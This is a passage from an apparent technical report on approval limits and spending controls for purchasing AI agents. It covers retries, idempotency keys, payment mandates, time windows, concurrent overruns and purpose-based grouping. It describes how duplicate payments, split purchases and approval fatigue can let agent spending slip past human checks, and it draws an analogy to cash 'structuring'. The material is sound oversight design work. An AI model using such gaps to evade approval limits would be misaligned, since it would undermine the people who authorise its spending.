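As a simplified example, suppose a task has 30 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of going wrong. The chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. With one check at the end, a mistake in the first step could mean redoing all 30. Checking after every ten steps adds two interruptions, but a mistake then means redoing at most ten steps, if the user spots it at the next check. If the agent makes fewer mistakes or each check takes longer, the best schedule has fewer checks.

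Zhou and colleagues had 48 people try both their schedule and checking only at the end. The schedule reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 39 people preferred it. In effect, the best unit for these tasks was a group of steps, larger than a command and smaller than a session.

The result doesn't transfer directly to an approval limit. The model measures losses in time and assumes that redoing the work repairs a mistake. An agent can redo a spreadsheet, but it may not be able to return an installed wall screen. Before an irreversible step, the interruption has to be weighed against the harm itself, and a check afterwards comes too late. The model also assumes that each check takes a fixed amount of the user's time. If attention declines with repetition, each check makes later ones less reliable, so the best number of checks would depend on how many the person had already answered.

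### What over-escalation costs and what a larger unit hides

That decline in attention makes over-escalation more than an annoyance. If a rule sends the manager the paper, lunch and keyboards as one $1,050 request, reviewing it takes perhaps a minute, but the greater harm may be that the manager pays less attention to a later request that matters. In Anthropic's experiment, the chance of catching a dangerous command fell by about 70% between the early prompts and those after the fiftieth. An office manager who gets a few requests a week is unlikely to tire in the same way, but someone who supervises many agents could receive 50 in a day.

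When people get too many prompts, they also enlarge the unit themselves. Anthropic found that by June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to let some commands run without asking. Most of these users' rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. A strict rule that requires approval for each command can therefore end with users approving a whole session at once.

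A larger unit means fewer requests, but it leaves out some details that a person would have seen in smaller ones. A plan to fit out a meeting room for about $2,250 shows the manager the total, which no single purchase does, but it may not show that $700 of this is for a wall screen. If the agent later chooses a $1,100 screen, the manager has already approved the plan without knowing about a change that might have altered their decision. A manager who approves a session has even less information, because they don't yet know what the agent will buy.

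Refusing a larger unit is also less precise. The manager may want the chairs but not the screen, and can't express that with a yes or no to the whole room. Refusing a smaller unit, such as one command, can be ambiguous because the person may want the agent to find another way or to drop the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people say which. If the manager refuses the chairs because the room is too expensive, an agent that takes this as a complaint about the chairs will look for cheaper ones.

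A request can also show more than one level of detail. Wang and colleagues found a few products that show a summary first and let the reviewer expand it. Zhong and colleagues propose holding back an agent's file changes until the session ends and showing the user their combined effect in one review, while still asking beforehand about access to sensitive files. For the meeting room, a request with a summary and details would show the $2,250 total above the four purchases, and the manager could reject just the screen. The software would first have to identify which four of the seven purchases to list.

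## Repeats, retries and what one approval covers

Software has to count each purchase correctly before it can add them together, and a lost connection can make that hard. Suppose the office agent tries to pay a vendor $900 and gets no reply. The payment may have failed, or it may have gone through and only the confirmation was lost. The agent can't tell which, so it sends the $900 again. Davidson and Goldman would both count two actions, because the agent sent the money at two different times. But an approval limit is meant to control spending, and the two attempts may have moved either $900 or $1,800.

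Agents often try again when they can't tell whether an action went through. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave models from three families 282 high-risk actions and made the outcome uncertain in four ways. Over 10,152 runs, the agents proposed an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when the acknowledgement was lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous reply and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. The researchers created the uncertainty on purpose, so these figures don't show how often agents repeat actions in ordinary use. Trying again is often sensible, and the harm depends on what the receiving software does with the repeat.

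### Labels that mark a repeat

The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label on a request that lets software recognise a repeat. Cloudflare's *Actions*, a guide to building tools for agents, describes a version in which the software keeps a permanent record of what the agent has done, called an action ledger. In the guide's example, a tool that charges invoice 17 would use the key `invoice:17`. The first time the agent asks, the software charges the invoice and stores the result under that key. If the agent asks again, the software finds the key and returns the stored result without charging the invoice again.

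Idempotency keys and aggregation keys both identify requests that share some feature. When calculating a total, software adds up the requests that share an aggregation key but counts those that share an idempotency key only once.

A key that is too broad blocks a real second purchase. If a developer built the key from the vendor and the amount, and the agent ordered another $300 of printer paper from Mart a month later, the software would return the old result and the agent would report a purchase that hadn't happened. Even an invoice number would be too broad if the vendor let customers pay one invoice in two equal instalments.

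If a key is too narrow, the software charges a repeat as a new purchase. Cloudflare therefore tells developers never to use a timestamp, a request number or a random value, because these change from one attempt to the next. If the developer supplies no key, the software makes one from the tool call. That doesn't help with retries, because each retry is a new tool call and gets a new key.

Even a well-chosen key may not prevent a repeat. Cloudflare says the action happens at most once only "on the happy path", when nothing goes wrong. The software records an action as pending before it starts. If the action fails or takes too long (30 seconds by default), the software deletes the record so that the agent can try again. But the payment company might still complete the first charge, and the retry would then charge the customer again. If the program crashes partway, the record stays pending,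 and after five minutes the software will by default allow the action to run again if the developer supplied a key. Cloudflare treats the key as the developer's assurance that a repeat is safe. A repeated payment is safe only if the payment company can recognise the repeat too.

### A $900 payment sent twice

A running total needs its own rule for repeats, which may differ from how the payment company handles them. Suppose the limit is $1,000, the total starts at zero, and the agent sends the $900 payment twice. The software has to handle the second send before it can determine whether the first one settled. As in the first section, we assume the manager approves whatever the rule holds back.

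| How the rule counts the sends | Only one payment settled | Both payments settled |
|---|---|---|
| As one action | Total $900, no request to the manager. This is correct. | Total $900, no request to the manager, but $1,800 has left the account. |
| As two actions | Total $1,800, so the manager gets a request before the second send. Only $900 has left the account. | Total $1,800, so the manager gets a request before the second send. The total is correct. |

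If both payments settle but the rule counts them as one action, the recorded total is $900 too low. The agent can then spend another $100 without asking, which brings actual spending to $1,900.

If the rule counts two actions and only one payment settles, the manager gets a request about $1,800 when the office has spent $900. This takes up the manager's attention as over-escalation does, though it doesn't quite fit the earlier definition, because the rule counted one payment twice rather than adding up unrelated ones. Unless someone corrects the total, even a $10 order will then need approval. The request still has some value, because a manager who can see that the second payment is a retry may check what happened to the first before agreeing.

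So the right count depends on the payment company. If it recognises the key and settles at most one of the sends, they can safely count as one. If it doesn't, it is safer to count both until a receipt or bank record shows that one failed, and then subtract that one.

### CapLease and the reuse of a single yes

An approval can be repeated by mistake, just as a payment can. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a user confirms one transfer of $500, and the system issues a token, a digital pass that works once. The transfer succeeds, but the acknowledgement gets lost. The agent asks again, and the system, which records only that the first token is used up, issues a second one. The agent then transfers another $500. It has used the user's one approval for two transfers, even though it used each token only once. Xu and colleagues call this semantic replay.

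The paper's solution, CapLease, keeps a record of the yes itself. It works as follows:

1. A separate check first decides whether the action is allowed at all. CapLease then builds an identity for the action from the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the resource it affects. Two calls with the same effect should get the same identity, even if the agent wrote them differently. The software rejects a call that it can't identify clearly.
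2. CapLease ties this identity to one confirmation event, the particular occasion on which the user said yes, and to a budget of uses. For the $500 transfer, the budget is one.
3. It stores a record and allows only one for each pair of action and confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the existing record back and no fresh authority. Starting a new session or handing the job to another agent makes no difference.
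4. Each use in the budget starts as "issued". To run the action, the agent must move a use to "prepared", and if several copies of the agent try this at once, only one succeeds. CapLease then creates an idempotency key for that use and sends it with the transfer.
5. When a receipt with the same key comes back, the use becomes "committed". If no receipt comes, CapLease tries again with the same key.

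With a budget of *b* uses, the intended guarantee is

effects ≤ uses started ≤ uses issued ≤ *b*.

The first inequality holds only if the receiving service recognises the key. Otherwise CapLease can limit how many uses the agent starts, but not how many times the money moves. When the researchers tested a service that ignored keys, they got duplicates.

In the 4,036 runs where agents repeated an action, a system that tracked only tokens issued a new token every time, while CapLease never did. A version that kept the same records on a server, without CapLease's special tokens, also never issued a new one. The protection therefore comes from recording the approval rather than from the token's design.

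Deciding which calls are equivalent is harder. Xu and colleagues tested 324 pairs of equivalent calls and 324 pairs of calls with different effects. Matching rules written for each tool reduced the share of missed equivalents from 13.9% to 0.9%. The rules never matched two calls with different effects, but with only 324 such pairs, the test could have missed a false-match rate of just under 1%. A missed equivalent could let a repeat through as new, and a false match could block a real second purchase. A badly chosen idempotency key can cause the same two errors.

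The confirmation event resolves the printer paper problem. Two identical $300 orders are two actions if the manager confirmed each one, and one action if the manager confirmed once and the agent sent the request twice. But this doesn't help much below an approval limit, where nobody confirms individual payments. A running total is made up of those payments, so the software still needs something like an order number to tell a repeat from a second purchase. CapLease doesn't group different purchases either. The desk parts and the chairs would have different identities, and its budget counts uses of one action, not dollars.

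### Agenra's permits for one exact call

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) takes a stricter approach to retries. It presents a language for writing agents' permissions and software that enforces them. In the paper's main example, an agent may send Alice the public part of a private report only once. The application can also require a permit, which approves one exact call.

The software uses up the permit before it runs the mail tool. If the mail server then fails, the agent can't use the same permit to try again, and the failed attempt counts against the limit of one send. If the agent produces the summary again and gets identical text, the old permit doesn't cover the new copy, because Agenra gives every result its own identity.

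So neither CapLease nor Agenra will send a second identical email under the first approval. CapLease treats it as the same action, for which the agent has already used its authority, while Agenra treats it as a different action, which nobody has approved. If the first attempt fails, CapLease can finish the job under the original approval, but Agenra needs a new permit and, in this example, a higher limit on sends. With a one-use permit, the agent would send the $900 payment at most once, but the vendor might never get paid.

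Developers can create the same problem by accident. *Show Me Your Settlement State Machine*, by insumermodel, describes a bug report about sample code for AP2, the payment protocol from the concert ticket example. The merchant's software marks a payment token as used before the payment settles. If settlement fails, no money moves, but the software rejects the buyer's next attempt because the token is already marked as used.

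### What a yes can cover

One approval can cover one exact call, any call within stated bounds, or a whole task, as when someone approves a coding agent's plan or session. AP2 supports the first two through mandates, which are digitally signed authorisations that other parties can check.

A closed payment mandate fixes the details of one checkout, including the payee, amount and payment method. If the user is present, they approve it directly. Otherwise, they approve an open mandate in advance, and the agent later signs a closed mandate within its bounds. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, these bounds can include a list of allowed payees, a range for each payment amount, a date range and a total budget. Recurrence rules can also set how many times the agent may reuse the open mandate and how often, such as monthly or on demand. A separate checkout mandate covers the goods.

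On day 1, the office manager could have signed an open mandate for the meeting room, allowing up to four payments to Alder, Birch and Cedar by day 9, of at most $700 each and $2,250 in total. All four purchases would have fitted, and the agent couldn't have used the mandate to buy lunch from Mart. There would have been no gap, because the manager would have approved the total before the first purchase. But this works only if someone already has a plan for the room on day 1.

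In grouping-rule terms, the measure is money, the aggregation key is the open mandate, the window is its range of dates, and the limit is the budget. A payment that breaks the bounds is usually refused, and AP2 provides no route to escalate it, because its *Agent Authorization* treats a mandate that doesn't approve the requested action as a final error. If the party checking the mandate can't tell whether the payment meets the bounds, a different error applies, which may send the decision back to the user.

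When each permission allows a limited number of uses, widening one can stop an agent from doing something it could do before. Shivakumar and colleagues describe an agent that may delete B once and A once, with software that checks the two permissions in that order. Suppose someone widens the first permission to cover either item. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the wider permission, and the remaining one covers only A. The agent can then delete A a second time but can no longer delete B.

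### Who keeps the running total in AP2

A budget works only if someone adds up the payments. AP2 requires that each new payment plus all earlier payments under the mandate stay within the budget, and that the new amount then go into the total. It doesn't specify who must keep that total.

Other parts of the specification suggest that the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, keeps the running total. The credential provider supplies the payment details, and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires it, and the payment network if one is involved, to check every constraint before releasing them. Neither can check a budget without knowing the total so far. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* makes the credential provider responsible for storing payment receipts, from which it could calculate the total.

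However, AP2 also has the agent store receipts and narrow the open mandate after each use. The agent's records can't be the main safeguard, because AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every agent as a potential attacker. The most reasonable reading is that the credential provider has to keep a total to do its job, though no rule explicitly assigns it that task.

The rules on double spending rely even more on the agent. It must not sign a second closed mandate under the same open one until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. In the $900 example, the agent would have no receipt after the timeout, so if it followed this rule it would not send the payment again. Read literally, the rule would also forbid the second purchase under a recurring mandate, since the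 first was not rejected. Presumably the recurrence rules are an exception, but the specification doesn't explain how the two sets of rules interact.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) pointed out a related weakness in an earlier version of AP2, which didn't require the party checking a mandate to make sure that the agent used it only once. They built a checker that records a unique number from each mandate and refuses to accept it again. It also checks that the task, agent and merchant match the ones the mandate was for. In simulations it stopped every attack they tried and took about 3.8 milliseconds per check. Their comparison system had neither check, so it was certain to stop none of the attacks. Version 0.2 tells the agent not to double spend, but still doesn't require other parties to check this, so the criticism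 seems to hold at least in part.

Even a careful credential provider may know only about the payments it handles. Suppose an open mandate has a $1,000 budget and allows two cards from different providers. Each provider could approve $900 and keep an accurate total, while the agent spent $1,800. A network that saw both payments might catch this, but AP2 doesn't describe a total that providers share.

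Dakota, a payment platform, instead reports how much of each budget remains, both for each payee and for all payees together. The agent can check this before it schedules a payment. Otherwise it might not learn until the due date, perhaps days later, that the payment is over budget and won't go through.

### Counting a currency swap once

A single operation can also have several steps that each list the same money. Circle offers wallets in which agents hold USDC and EURC, digital currencies tied to the dollar and the euro. To swap USDC for another currency, the wallet first gives a program permission to take a certain amount, and the program then takes that amount and exchanges it. The first step is called a token approval, though it doesn't mean a person has approved anything. If software counted both steps, a $900 swap would use $1,800 of a spending limit.

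Circle counts the token approval at its full amount when the agent submits it, so the swap counts once. It treats a bridge, which moves money from one blockchain to another, the same way. Both count towards the wallet's daily, weekly and monthly limits, and Circle rejects any request that would exceed one of them.

It makes sense to count the first step and not the second because once a program has permission to take the money, it can do so outside Circle, where Circle's checks don't apply. The token approval may therefore be the last point at which Circle can stop the payment. Setting a limit doesn't cancel permissions the wallet gave before the limits existed, so the total may not include money that programs take outside Circle under those permissions.

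The disadvantage is that the total measures what the agent has allowed others to take, which may be more than it spends. With a daily limit of $1,000, an agent that lets a program take up to $1,000 and then swaps only $200 has used its whole limit for the day. Circle advises approving only the amount needed. The choice of step also determines which day's total the transaction counts towards. If the agent submits a token approval just before midnight and the swap follows just after, the full approved amount counts towards the first day.

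## Grouping by time

Circle's midnight problem arises because its limits group transactions by time. Such a rule adds up everything an agent spends within a window, whatever the money is for. Software can apply it using only the amount and time of each purchase, which almost any payment record includes. But the rule can lump together unrelated purchases made on the same day, and it can split the purchases for one job across several windows if the job takes weeks.

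### Four kinds of window

Suppose an agent makes purchases of a₁, a₂, a₃, … at times t₁, t₂, t₃, …. The table gives the running total at time t for four kinds of window. W is the length of a window, and h is the half-life, the time a purchase takes to lose half its weight.

| Window | Running total at time t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Sum of aᵢ for purchases since the current window began | Spending today |
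| Rolling | Sum of aᵢ for purchases with t − W < tᵢ ≤ t | Spending in the past 24 hours |
| Decaying | Sum of aᵢ × (½)^((t − tᵢ)/h) for all purchases so far | With h = 7 days, a $600 purchase counts as $300 after a week |
| Lifetime cap | Sum of aᵢ for all purchases so far | Spending since the agent started |

*APEX* (2026), a system for agents that pay for online services, uses a fixed window. It adds each proposed payment to the day's spending and blocks the payment if the sum exceeds the daily budget.

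MetaMask's *Outflow policy* describes a rolling window for a cryptocurrency wallet that agents can use. The user limits how much value can leave the wallet in any 24 hours, and MetaMask asks for the user's approval when a transaction would exceed that amount. This makes it an approval limit, whereas many other spending controls block the transaction. The total can overstate how much the user has given up. If an agent swaps $10 of one currency for a second and then swaps that for a third, MetaMask counts $20. The total can also understate how much the user has given up, because MetaMask doesn't count some signatures that let another program take money later.

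A prepaid balance works as a lifetime cap. Fireblocks, which provides digital wallets to companies, advises them to keep only a small working budget in an agent's wallet, because the agent can never spend more than the balance. It also advises topping up the wallet on a schedule, which makes the cap work much like a fixed window. If a company restores the balance to $1,000 every Monday, the agent can spend $1,000 on Sunday night and another $1,000 after the top-up. Fireblocks therefore recommends an hourly or daily limit as well.

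A decaying window needs little storage, since the software keeps only the latest total and the time it last changed. A rolling window has to keep every purchase until it drops out. But a decaying total is hard to explain. A manager can check that four receipts add up to $1,500, but would need a calculator to see why the same receipts count as $1,114 three days later.

### How much each window lets through

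Under a fixed window with limit L, an agent can spend L at the end of one window and L again at the start of the next. With a limit of $1,000 per calendar day, it could buy $1,000 of furniture at 11:59 p.m. and another $1,000 at 12:01 a.m. without approval. It can't spend more than 2L without approval in any period the length of one window, because such a period overlaps at most two windows.

A rolling window prevents this. At 12:01 a.m. the total for the past 24 hours still includes the first $1,000, so the second purchase goes to the manager. But the agent can still spend about L in every window, so a limit of $1,000 per 24 hours allows up to $30,000 in 30 days without any single day looking unusual.

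Longer windows allow less spending over the month. A seven-day rolling window with the same limit allows at most $5,000 in 30 days, in five $1,000 purchases a week apart. With a decaying window, an agent at the limit regains room at about 0.69 × L/h. For a $1,000 limit and a half-life of seven days, that is $99 a day, so an agent that starts from zero could spend just under $4,000 in 30 days.

Only a lifetime cap permanently limits the total, but ordinary spending uses it up too. An office that spends $200 a day would exceed a $1,000 cap on the sixth day, and from then on every purchase, however small, would need approval. A lifetime cap makes more sense for an agent with a single job and a known budget.

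### How long the window should be

A longer window leaves less room for slow splitting, but it also includes more ordinary spending. If the office normally spends $200 a day, it spends about $1,400 in seven days. With a seven-day limit of $1,000, the manager would get approval requests nearly every week, so the limit has to rise with the window.

A simple model gives an idea of how far. Suppose ordinary daily totals are independent of one another, with mean m and standard deviation s, a measure of how much they vary. Over T days, the mean of the total is mT. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, also grows in proportion to T, so the standard deviation of the total is s√T. It grows more slowly than the mean because high and low days partly cancel out. The company can then set its limit z standard deviations above the mean:

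limit = mT + zs√T

If the totals roughly follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, the chance that ordinary spending exceeds this limit depends only on z. With z = 2 it is about 2.3% per window, whether the window is a day or a month.

The agent can add zs√T to ordinary spending in each T-day window before the expected total reaches the limit, or zs/√T a day if the extra spending is spread evenly. The table uses m = $200, s = $100 and z = 2.

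| Window | Limit | Extra room per window | Extra room per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $400 | $200 | $200 |
| 4 days | $1,200 | $400 | $100 |
| 25 days | $6,000 | $1,000 | $40 |
| 100 days | $22,000 | $2,000 | $20 |

To halve the daily room for extra spending, the window must be four times as long. A longer window also leaves more room in total, and the agent doesn't have to spread the extra spending evenly. Under the 25-day limit, it could spend an extra $1,000 in one afternoon, which the one-day limit would almost certainly have caught. A company that used both limits would leave room for about $200 extra in a day and $1,000 in 25 days, but it would get more false alarms than with either limit alone.

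Some systems combine time windows and can respond differently to each. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes software that controls a company's spending on AI models. In its sample rules, a user who reaches a daily amount has to pause for some hours, while reaching a weekly amount leads to an email to the company's leadership after the week ends. Users also get a warning at 90% of a monthly limit. The pause happens only once per daily window, so someone who reaches the daily amount early could resume spending later the same day.

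The figures in the table are only an illustration, and real spending can break each of the model's assumptions:

- Purchases for a project come in clusters, so one expensive day makes another more likely. In the extreme case, where every day in a window is equally high or low, the standard deviation of the total is sT. The extra room is then zs a day for any window length, so a longer window gains nothing.
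- Daily totals may look nothing like a bell curve. If an office buys nothing on most days and spends $1,500 on a few, the 2.3% figure could be badly wrong, especially for short windows.
- Average spending changes. If the company recalculates m from recent records, an agent that spends a little more each month gradually raises its own limit.
- Rolling windows overlap. One unusual day stays in a 25-day total for 25 days, so false alarms tend to come in runs.

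The model also sets the limit by what is unusual for the office, which may differ from what the manager wants to approve. The 25-day limit leaves enough extra room for a $900 sofa, and the manager may or may not be happy with that.

### Windows applied to the ledger

The ledger's limit is $1,000 throughout. The table shows the running total at the end of each day on which the agent bought something, assuming it made the day 1 purchases in the order listed.

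| Window | Day 1 | Day 4 | Day 8 | Day 9 | Purchases sent to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar day | $1,500 | $700 | $600 | $500 | Lunch, keyboards |
| Fixed week starting on day 1 | $1,500 | $2,200 | $600 | $1,100 | Lunch, keyboards, screen, installation |
| Rolling seven days | $1,500 | $2,200 | $1,300 | $1,800 | Lunch, keyboards, screen, chairs, installation |
| Decaying, half-life of seven days | $1,500 | $1,814 | $1,821 | $2,149 | Lunch, keyboards, screen, chairs, installation |
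| Lifetime cap | $1,500 | $2,200 | $2,800 | $3,300 | Lunch, keyboards, screen, chairs, installation, and everything after |

Grouping by calendar day produces both errors. On day 1, the desk parts and the paper bring the total to $750, and the team lunch takes it to $1,100. The manager gets a request about lunch, and then another about keyboards, only because the rule adds unrelated purchases together. Whichever purchase came third would have crossed the limit, because any three of the day's purchases total more than $1,000 and no two do. The meeting room remains a gap because its four purchases fall on four different days.

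A rolling 24-hour window might have done better. If the agent ordered the chairs on the afternoon of day 8 and booked the installation the next morning, the total would have been $1,100, all of it for the meeting room. The result depends on the time of day, which the ledger doesn't record.

The rolling seven-day window closes the gap. On day 4 its total includes the desk parts and the screen, which come to $1,150 by themselves, so that request is justified, as are the ones on days 8 and 9. The requests about lunch and keyboards are still over-escalation. The manager also never sees the full $2,250 in a single request. The $2,200 on day 4 includes $1,050 of routine purchases, and by day 9 the desk parts have dropped out of the window.

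This success also depends on the agent's timing. If it had made the four meeting-room purchases eight days apart, each would have been the only purchase in the window. In a week with no project, the paper, lunch and keyboards would still total $1,050 and go to the manager, even if the agent bought them on three separate days.

### Purchases that arrive together

So far we have assumed that the running total is up to date when the software checks it. Suppose the office has spent $300 today, and two copies of the agent each propose a $600 order at the same moment. If the software checks both orders against the recorded $300, it gets $900 each time and allows both, bringing the day's spending to $1,500.

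Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, which covers budgets for calls to AI models over fixed or rolling windows, warns developers that a burst of simultaneous calls can briefly exceed the limit before Cloudflare starts blocking new ones. This happens because Cloudflare records the cost of a call only after the call finishes. MetaMask likewise adds a transaction to its 24-hour total only once the transaction is confirmed, but its documentation doesn't explain what happens if a second transaction arrives before then.

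Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the problem with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each sub-agent made one model call costing 23 units. In all 30 trials, the three sub-agents checked the budget before any had recorded its spending, so together they spent 69 units. The trials were nearly identical by design, so they show how the overrun happens but not how often it occurs in practice. Khan also collected 110 public reports of budget overruns and missing budget controls in agent software, and classed 11 under this pattern.

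To prevent this, the software can reserve the money before each purchase. It checks the purchase and adds its maximum cost to the running total in one operation, then corrects the amount after the purchase. *AESP*, the payment protocol from the first section, does this. In the example of the two $600 orders, the first would raise the total to $900 at once, and the second would go to the manager. The second order's $600 should stay reserved while the manager decides. Otherwise the agent could place more orders, and the total in the manager's request would be out of date.

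Reserving funds before each call kept Khan's sub-agents within the budget, but they also did less work. The cost of a model call depends on how much text the model writes, which isn't known in advance, so the software had to reserve 31 units for a call that cost 23. Two reservations would have come to 62 units, which exceeded the budget, so the software let one sub-agent run and refused the other two, although the budget could have covered two calls. Khan's standard method of estimating costs reserved four to six times what calls cost. A more exact method reserved about the right amount but delayed each call by 0.9 to 1.7 seconds. Reserving funds for purchases is easier because most have a known price.

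A reservation also needs a rule for purchases whose outcome is unknown. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes system software for agents with two kinds of budget control: a quick check, which rejects requests that can't fit in the budget but sets nothing aside, and a reservation, which survives a crash. If the software can confirm that an operation never started, it releases the reservation. If the operation may have gone through and no better measurement is available, it counts the maximum against the budget. These budgets cover resources such as computing time and model calls, but the same rule would work for money, as with the earlier $900 payment that got no reply.

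Another solution is to divide the budget in advance so that agents don't share a total. In *Concordat* (2026), software for coordinating agents, an agent that hands over work also hands over part of its budget and can no longer spend that part itself. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could enlarge its own budget by handing one over. Dividing a budget can also leave every part too small to use. When Khan gave each of the three sub-agents 20 of the 60 units, none had the 31 it needed to reserve, so none could run. With 100 units to divide, all three ran and spent 69 in total.

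### Checking before the total is complete

A running total can be accurate when the software checks it but exceed the limit later, as more amounts come in. Kurady and colleagues call this threshold laundering and give an example from insurance. Before offering a price, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years. The first document lists $210,000 of losses, so the customer passes the check. A later document adds a $75,000 claim from the same period, bringing the total to $285,000. But the check has already run, so the software offers a price without involving the manager.

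Kurady and colleagues agree that running the check last works for a single quantity, but they object that an insurer may check several, such as losses, premiums and exposure, and that each becomes final at a different step. They propose recalculating the totals from the original records just before the insurer commits itself. This is also a check at the end, so they disagree with the simpler approach less than it first appears. Their main point is that a late check needs access to the whole history and to rules that belonged to earlier steps.

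The insurer can wait because it commits itself only once per customer, whereas the office agent commits money with every purchase. The seven-day window requires the manager's approval on day 4, after the office has paid for the desk parts. If the manager refuses the screen, the office has $450 of parts for a room it may never finish.

Late records cause a similar problem. Kurady and colleagues note that computers' clocks can disagree and that reports of events can arrive out of order. Suppose the agent buys something at 11:50 p.m. and the record arrives at 12:10 a.m. If the software uses the arrival time, it counts the purchase toward the next day. If it uses the purchase time, it counts the purchase toward the right day, but too late to affect any decision it made that day.

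### Cash reports and the offence of structuring

US law has long used a fixed window, the business day, to group cash transactions. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* sets out how to add up smaller ones. A bank must treat several transactions across its US branches as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 paid in, or more than $10,000 taken out, in one business day. Deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count towards the next business day.

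The window can therefore be longer than a day. If a customer deposits $6,000 on Saturday and $6,000 on Monday, the bank adds them together and files a report. It doesn't do this for deposits of $6,000 on Monday afternoon and $6,000 on Tuesday morning, although they are closer together.

Unlike an approval limit, the reporting rule doesn't delay transactions. According to FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, part of a manual for US bank examiners, a bank has 15 days to file, so it can wait until the day's total is complete. An agent's manager can't wait for that total if the purpose of the limit is to decide before the money leaves.

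*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that in 1987 the Treasury introduced the rule for adding up transactions because people were splitting them to avoid reports. The rule has caused some of the problems of over-escalation. Officials from two law enforcement bodies told GAO that large combined reports may join unrelated transactions, which makes the money harder to trace. One bank described reports with more than 750 parties. In the government's main database, agencies opened only about 5.4% of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The unopened reports weren't necessarily useless, but the proportion suggests that banks report far more than investigators can use.

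The amount matters as well as the window. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. GAO calculated that this adjustment would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% in every year since 2014. About 21.5 million reports were filed for 2025, according to a letter from lawmakers summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury was considering higher thresholds.

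A daily total does not stop splitting, and a higher threshold would not either. A customer could deposit $9,900 every business day without triggering a report. US law therefore makes it a crime, called structuring, to arrange cash transactions in order to evade the report. FFIEC's *Appendix G* explains that the transactions can be of any amount, at one or more banks and on one or more days, and need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any one day. FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* gives the maximum prison sentence as five years, or ten in aggravated cases.

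The offence isn't limited to deposits made within a set period, so spacing them out is no defence. But someone has to establish the customer's purpose, and dates and amounts may not be enough. In an example from FFIEC, a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank shouldn't assume that this is structuring, and may need to look into the transactions and the customer's history. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, likewise said in joint guidance with bank regulators that amounts near $10,000 don't by themselves oblige a bank to report suspicious activity. For that obligation to apply, the bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed the transactions to evade a report.

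A ban on evasion wouldn't help the office manager if the agent split the meeting-room purchases by accident, even though they were all for the same room.

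## Grouping by shared purpose

A rule that adds up everything bought for the same purpose would catch the meeting room whether or not the agent meant to split it. The aggregation key is the step's purpose, and the window lasts as long as the job. Dates, vendors and budgets don't affect the grouping.

Suppose the software records the purpose of each purchase as the manager would describe it. The desk parts bring the meeting room's total to $450 on day 1. On day 4 the wall screen takes it to $1,150, and the manager gets a request. The chairs and the installation lead to further requests, at $1,750 and $2,250. Unlike any of the time windows, this rule catches the combined spending on the meeting room and still lets the paper, lunch and keyboards through, because each serves a separate purpose.

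The ledger marks those three purchases as "Routine", which means that they belong to no larger job. Software that treated "Routine" as a purpose would add them up to $1,050 and hold the keyboards, so the rule has to put each routine purchase in its own group.

Grouping purchases by purpose comes closer than grouping them by time to what a principal cares about. The manager wants to decide whether the company should have a new meeting room at that price, and purchase dates are only a clue to which items are for the room. But a manager worried about favouritism would want to know how much one vendor was getting, whatever the purchases were for.

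### One purchase, several purposes

The result depends heavily on how broadly someone describes the purpose. The table applies the same $1,000 limit to four true descriptions.

| Purpose on record | Largest group | Purchases sent to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Each purchase is its own task | Wall screen, $700 | None |
| Getting furniture | Desk parts and chairs, $1,050 | Chairs |
| Fitting out the meeting room | Four purchases, $2,250 | Screen, chairs, installation |
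| Running the office | All seven, $3,300 | Lunch, keyboards, screen, chairs, installation |

If the agent logs each purchase under its own task, such as "buy a wall screen", the rule becomes a per-purchase limit and nothing escalates. If the purpose is running the office, the rule becomes a lifetime cap, and the manager gets a request about the team lunch on day 1. Both failures have the same cause, which can be stated as an argument:

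1. Most purposes serve further purposes, as the answers to Anscombe's "Why?" did. A purchase therefore belongs to a series of groups, each inside the next.
2. Adding purchases to a group never lowers its total, so a wider purpose has a total at least as large as a narrower one.
3. The same limit can therefore give different answers at different levels, and the rule needs one level to give one answer.
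4. The item, price, date and vendor are the same whichever level one chooses.
5. So the level has to come from somewhere other than the steps.

Checking every level against the same limit would again hold the lunch for approval because, by the second point, the widest purpose always reaches the limit first or at the same time. A company could instead set a different limit for each level, such as $1,000 for a job and $5,000 for a month of running the office. That would work better, but someone would still have to decide what counts as a job.

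We can also infer something about purpose from the steps themselves. Desk parts, chairs and a wall screen go together in a way that printer paper and lunch don't, which is good evidence that they could all be for one room. But they could also be part of a wider job. If the company were renovating the whole floor, the same four purchases would be a small part of the work, and their receipts would look the same.

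The rule can still be useful despite this argument. A manager who has a particular job in mind can name it, and the software can then group actions at that level. The practical problem is getting this information to the software and keeping it accurate as the work proceeds.

### Who decides what a purchase is for

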